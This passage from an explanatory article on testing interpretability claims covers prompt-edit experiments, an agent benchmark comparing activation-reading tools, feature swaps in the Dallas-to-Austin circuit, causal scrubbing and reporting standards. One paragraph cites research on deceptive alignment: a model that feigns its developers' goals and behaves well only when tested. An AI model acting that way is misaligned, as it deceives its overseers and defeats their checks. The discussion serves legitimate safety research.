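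3. An agent runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a function called randomNum in a short program. The function multiplies a random fraction by one parameter, rounds down and adds the other. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. This type of error appeared in 26 of 30 responses. The parameters were named "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

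The edit exposed a shortcut without anyone looking inside the model. Gemma had relied on the names, so it can't have been working reliably through the arithmetic in the code. We still don't know how it reached the right answer after the change. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations concern behaviour, not internal computation or training data.

#### Does reading activations help?

They then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They filtered out claims with vague causes, results that an agent couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once.

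| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 4,714 | 4,714 |
| Investigations | 1,408 | 1,320 |
| Claims before filtering | 4,433 | 4,041 |
| Claims in the final test | 1,294 | 1,497 |

An agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), a natural-language autoencoder (which describes an activation in words), and a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature.

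None of them helped. The table gives each agent's AUC on the claims about Gemma (0.5 is chance level):

| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result was the same with more tool calls, on the unfiltered claims, and for Qwen3-8B. The agents did use the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

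Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the autoencoder's descriptions. These usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one failure, Gemma filled in a Twitch channel name the user never mentioned, "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

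This result is less surprising given the causal ladder, because the tools only read activations, which gives associations, while the agents had to predict the effect of an intervention. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations or prompts, because those would nearly let the agents run the experiment whose result they had to predict. CHIVE is therefore not evidence against patching or circuit analysis. It also selects behaviours whose causes a prompt edit can expose, which favours an agent that can read the prompt. The same kinds of tool have helped in tests where researchers fine-tuned a model to hide a concept that appears in its activations but not in the conversation.

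Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, to investigate questions such as whether a model knew that its code concealed misbehaviour. It may be hard to design a prompt edit that answers such a question. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues say that the tools can still be valuable for such questions, but any causal claims based on them are only suggestive.

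### When the tested inputs can't decide

The case for looking inside a model is strongest when a sound procedure and a shortcut give the same outputs on everything researchers have tried. Different ways of adding can easily give the same answers, even the same wrong ones. A model that fails to carry the 1 would answer 85 to 36+59. So would a model that combines the correct last digit with an estimate of 89, because 85 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 89.

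Testing more inputs could help distinguish the procedures. The right answer to 31+54 is 85, and there is nothing to carry, so a forgotten carry can't cause an error. But a model that relies on an estimate would wrongly answer 95 if its estimate was 91. With enough such errors, a researcher could tell the procedures apart from behaviour alone, but a model that is very good at two-digit sums may not make enough of them.

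The two-step route and the shortcut both lead to "Austin" on the Dallas prompt, so the answer alone can't show which one the model used. When Lindsey and colleagues left the prompt unchanged but suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a pure shortcut couldn't explain. Suppressing the features for Dallas instead led the model to name other state capitals, and suppressing those that promote names of capitals led it to produce words that weren't capitals.

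A prompt edit can't easily replace this experiment. If a researcher wrote that Dallas now belongs to California and the model answered "Sacramento", it might be following the new sentence but still use the shortcut on the original prompt. The internal swap tests the original prompt, but it puts the model in an unusual state. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the new features more strongly when those features represented a place that wasn't a US state, which suggests that they fitted the circuit less naturally.

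Someone who only wants correct capitals might not care which route the model takes, since they could test it on a thousand cities and use the error rate. The route matters if they need to predict its answers for cities they haven't tested, or if the tests might affect its behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during training while pursuing others. They argue that behavioural safety measures such as red-teaming are not robust to this. A model that behaves well because someone is testing it can produce the same test results as one that always behaves well.

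### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 as a way to test an existing hypothesis about a model's mechanism. The hypothesis must state what information each part of the mechanism passes on, and therefore what it ignores. Researchers can then check whether the output stays the same when they change the ignored information.

As before, $c(x)$ is a part's activation on prompt $x$. Let $I(x)$ be the information that the hypothesis says the part passes on. Researchers pick another prompt $x'$ at random from those with $I(x') = I(x)$ and replace $c(x)$ with $c(x')$. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do about as well as before:

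$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x \text{ with } c \to c(x')))\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x))\big]$$

where $L$ measures how badly the output does on the task.

For example, the hypothesis might be that one part of the model passes on only the last digit of the sum, so $I(x)$ is the last digit of $a+b$. For 36+59, the replacement activation could come from 12+43, which is 55, or from 28+17, which is 45. The model should still answer 95 in both cases. If it answers 85 with the activation from 12+43, where there is nothing to carry, the part probably also passes on whether to carry a 1, and the hypothesis is wrong.

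A full test does this for every part of the proposed mechanism at once and also replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from unrelated prompts. This is stricter than ablating one part, because the hypothesis has to account for all the information the model needs.

#### What it can't establish

The test checks which prompts a part treats alike, but different computations can group prompts in the same way. Suppose the part actually computes the last digit of $3(a+b)$. Two sums have the same last digit exactly when their triples do, so both hypotheses allow the same replacements and get identical scores. The test also can't show whether the part looks the digit up in a table or works it out by counting.

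A hypothesis can also pass the test by being vague. If it says that a part of the model carries everything about the prompt, the only allowed replacement comes from an identical prompt, so the output can't change. A good score therefore means little unless the hypothesis rules out a lot.

An average score can hide mistakes, as it does with circuit faithfulness. A bad score is also ambiguous, because mixing activations from different prompts can itself disrupt the model.

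Joshi and colleagues place causal scrubbing on the counterfactual rung in one table, but elsewhere they cite it among methods that give interventional evidence. The second description fits its usual score better, because that score averages over many prompts and random replacements. Either way, passing the test means that a serious attempt to refute the proposed mechanism has failed. A rival mechanism that allows the same replacements would also pass.

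### What to report

Practitioners often lack a clear standard for this kind of checking. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality had been a problem. About a quarter either hadn't tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

Tokens are enough when the claim is about how outputs respond to inputs, and data is enough when it is about how training affects outputs. The other two claims require experiments inside the model:

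| Claim | Minimum evidence | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on these tokens | Outputs after replacing the tokens | The replacements, the range of prompts and how often the answer changed |
| Such data shaped the answer | Retraining without the data, or an influence estimate that retraining has confirmed | How much data was removed, the number of seeds and whether training started from scratch |
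| The answer needs these parts | More damage from ablating them than from ablating matched random parts | All six ablation choices, the effect on other tasks and any search for backups |
| These steps compute the answer | Correct predictions when researchers change intermediate results, including cases where rival procedures predict something else | The rivals considered, the failed predictions and any part of the computation left unexplained |
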